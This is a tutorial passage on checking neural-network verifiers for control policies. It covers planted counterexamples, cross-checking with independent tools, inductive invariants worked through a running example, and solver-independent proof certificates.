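The next check is to give the verifier a problem with a known violation. In the running example, the reader can change the unsafe condition to x ≥ 4, which the policy reaches from x = 1 in one step. The tool should find this crossing. An incomplete tool may return "unknown", but a result of "verified" would reveal a serious error.

Another useful check is to change the policy, which tests how the tool handles the network. If the constant 1.2 becomes 0.9, d rises to 0.1 at states 4 and 5, and the policy picks "go" at both. Nothing changes at the other states. A tool that still reports the high region as unreachable from low may have loaded the old network or encoded the new one wrongly.

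Benchmarks provide harder tests of the same kind. Kaulen and colleagues included a version of SoundnessBench in the 2025 competition in which every case had a counterexample, so any claimed proof pointed to a bug. Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, turns 100 logical formulas into networks, much like the construction used to prove that verification is NP-hard. Only half the formulas have a solution, so the benchmark can expose both false proofs and false alarms. The planted case should use the same types of layer as the real policy, because a test on fully connected ReLU layers would not have revealed the pooling bug.

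### Run a second tool

A second tool can catch a false proof only if it doesn't share the faulty part of the first. NeuralSAT would have confirmed α,β-CROWN's false proofs on the pooling networks, because both relied on auto_LiRPA. At least six of the 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026 can use Gurobi. The reader should therefore check which libraries and solvers two tools use before comparing their results, and write the property separately for each tool so that they don't share an encoding error.

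If one tool reports a proof and the other returns a valid counterexample, the proof is wrong. A result of "unknown" from the second tool does not contradict the proof, because that tool's bounds may be looser. Lin and colleagues compared their method with the verifier NNV on a rover that had to avoid one obstacle. NNV's set of potentially unsafe states was 1.9 times as large as theirs for a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds, so NNV left undecided many states that their method certified as safe.

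### Check an inductive invariant

The strongest check needs more than a verdict from the tool. For a safety proof, the tool can return an inductive invariant, which the reader can check without trusting the search that found it. In the running example, let the start states be x ≤ 2 and the unsafe states x ≥ 5. The set I = {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} proves safety if it meets three conditions:

1. It contains every start state. It does, because 0, 1 and 2 are in I.
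2. No step leaves it. The policy leads from 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 3, 4, 1, 2 and 3.
3. It contains no unsafe state. It doesn't, because the unsafe states begin at 5.

By induction, every run stays in I forever. A wrong set fails one of the conditions. For example, {0, 1, 2, 3} fails the second because 1 leads to 4, while {0, …, 5} fails the third. A failed check rules out the set as a certificate, but the policy may still be safe.

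Checking the proof is simpler than finding it because the reader already has the set, and each condition involves at most one step. The 11 states in the example have 2,048 subsets, and a verifier may go through many rounds of refinement before it finds a suitable one. For a large set, the reader can check the second condition with a query for a state in I that has a successor outside I.

In a region graph, the union of all regions the search reached is already an invariant. The reader can ignore the earlier rounds of refinement and check only that no step leaves the final union. This may save little work, because the last round is the one that explores everything the policy can reach. For a proof that covers a fixed number of steps, the certificate is the list of computed sets, and the second condition becomes that each set contains every successor of the states in the previous set.

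The cersyve benchmark applies this idea to control systems. Each certificate is a neural network that marks a set of states as safe. The verifier must prove that this set respects the safety constraints and that the system cannot leave it. Of the 12 certificates in 2026, six were valid and six were not, so an invariant produced by training needs checking even when it looks plausible.

The check has to use the actual system's states and dynamics. For real-valued x, the interval from 0 to 4 fails the check because 1.3 leads to 4.3.

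### Certificates for a single step

For a large set, checking the second condition still requires a solver, which may have bugs. A proof-producing verifier outputs a proof that each query has no solution, and a small separate program can check that proof.

Take the query for "go" from middle to high in the running example, where x is 4, 5 or 6 and d must be positive. The certificate splits it into two cases:

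| case | d in this case | inequalities to add | sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 4 | x − 4.2 | x − 4.2 > 0 and 4 − x ≥ 0 | −0.2 > 0 |
| x ≥ 5 | 4.8 − x | 4.8 − x > 0 and x − 5 ≥ 0 | −0.2 > 0 |

Both sums are false, so neither case has a solution. The checker confirms that the two cases cover every integer, that each ReLU unit has the right on/off setting in each case, and that the sums are correct. The check doesn't depend on how the solver chose the cases. The checker can also use exact fractions, which avoids the solver's rounding errors.

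In larger queries, the certificate gives a multiplier for each inequality, which the checker applies before adding the inequalities together. By Farkas' lemma, such multipliers exist whenever a finite set of linear inequalities has no solution. The main drawback is the certificate's length, because it must cover every case the solver split off.

Zhou and colleagues note that each existing proof-producing verifier is tied to a particular solver and can't check the results of most other tools. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs for "unsat" answers as a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP, so the competition still accepted these answers without proofs in 2026.
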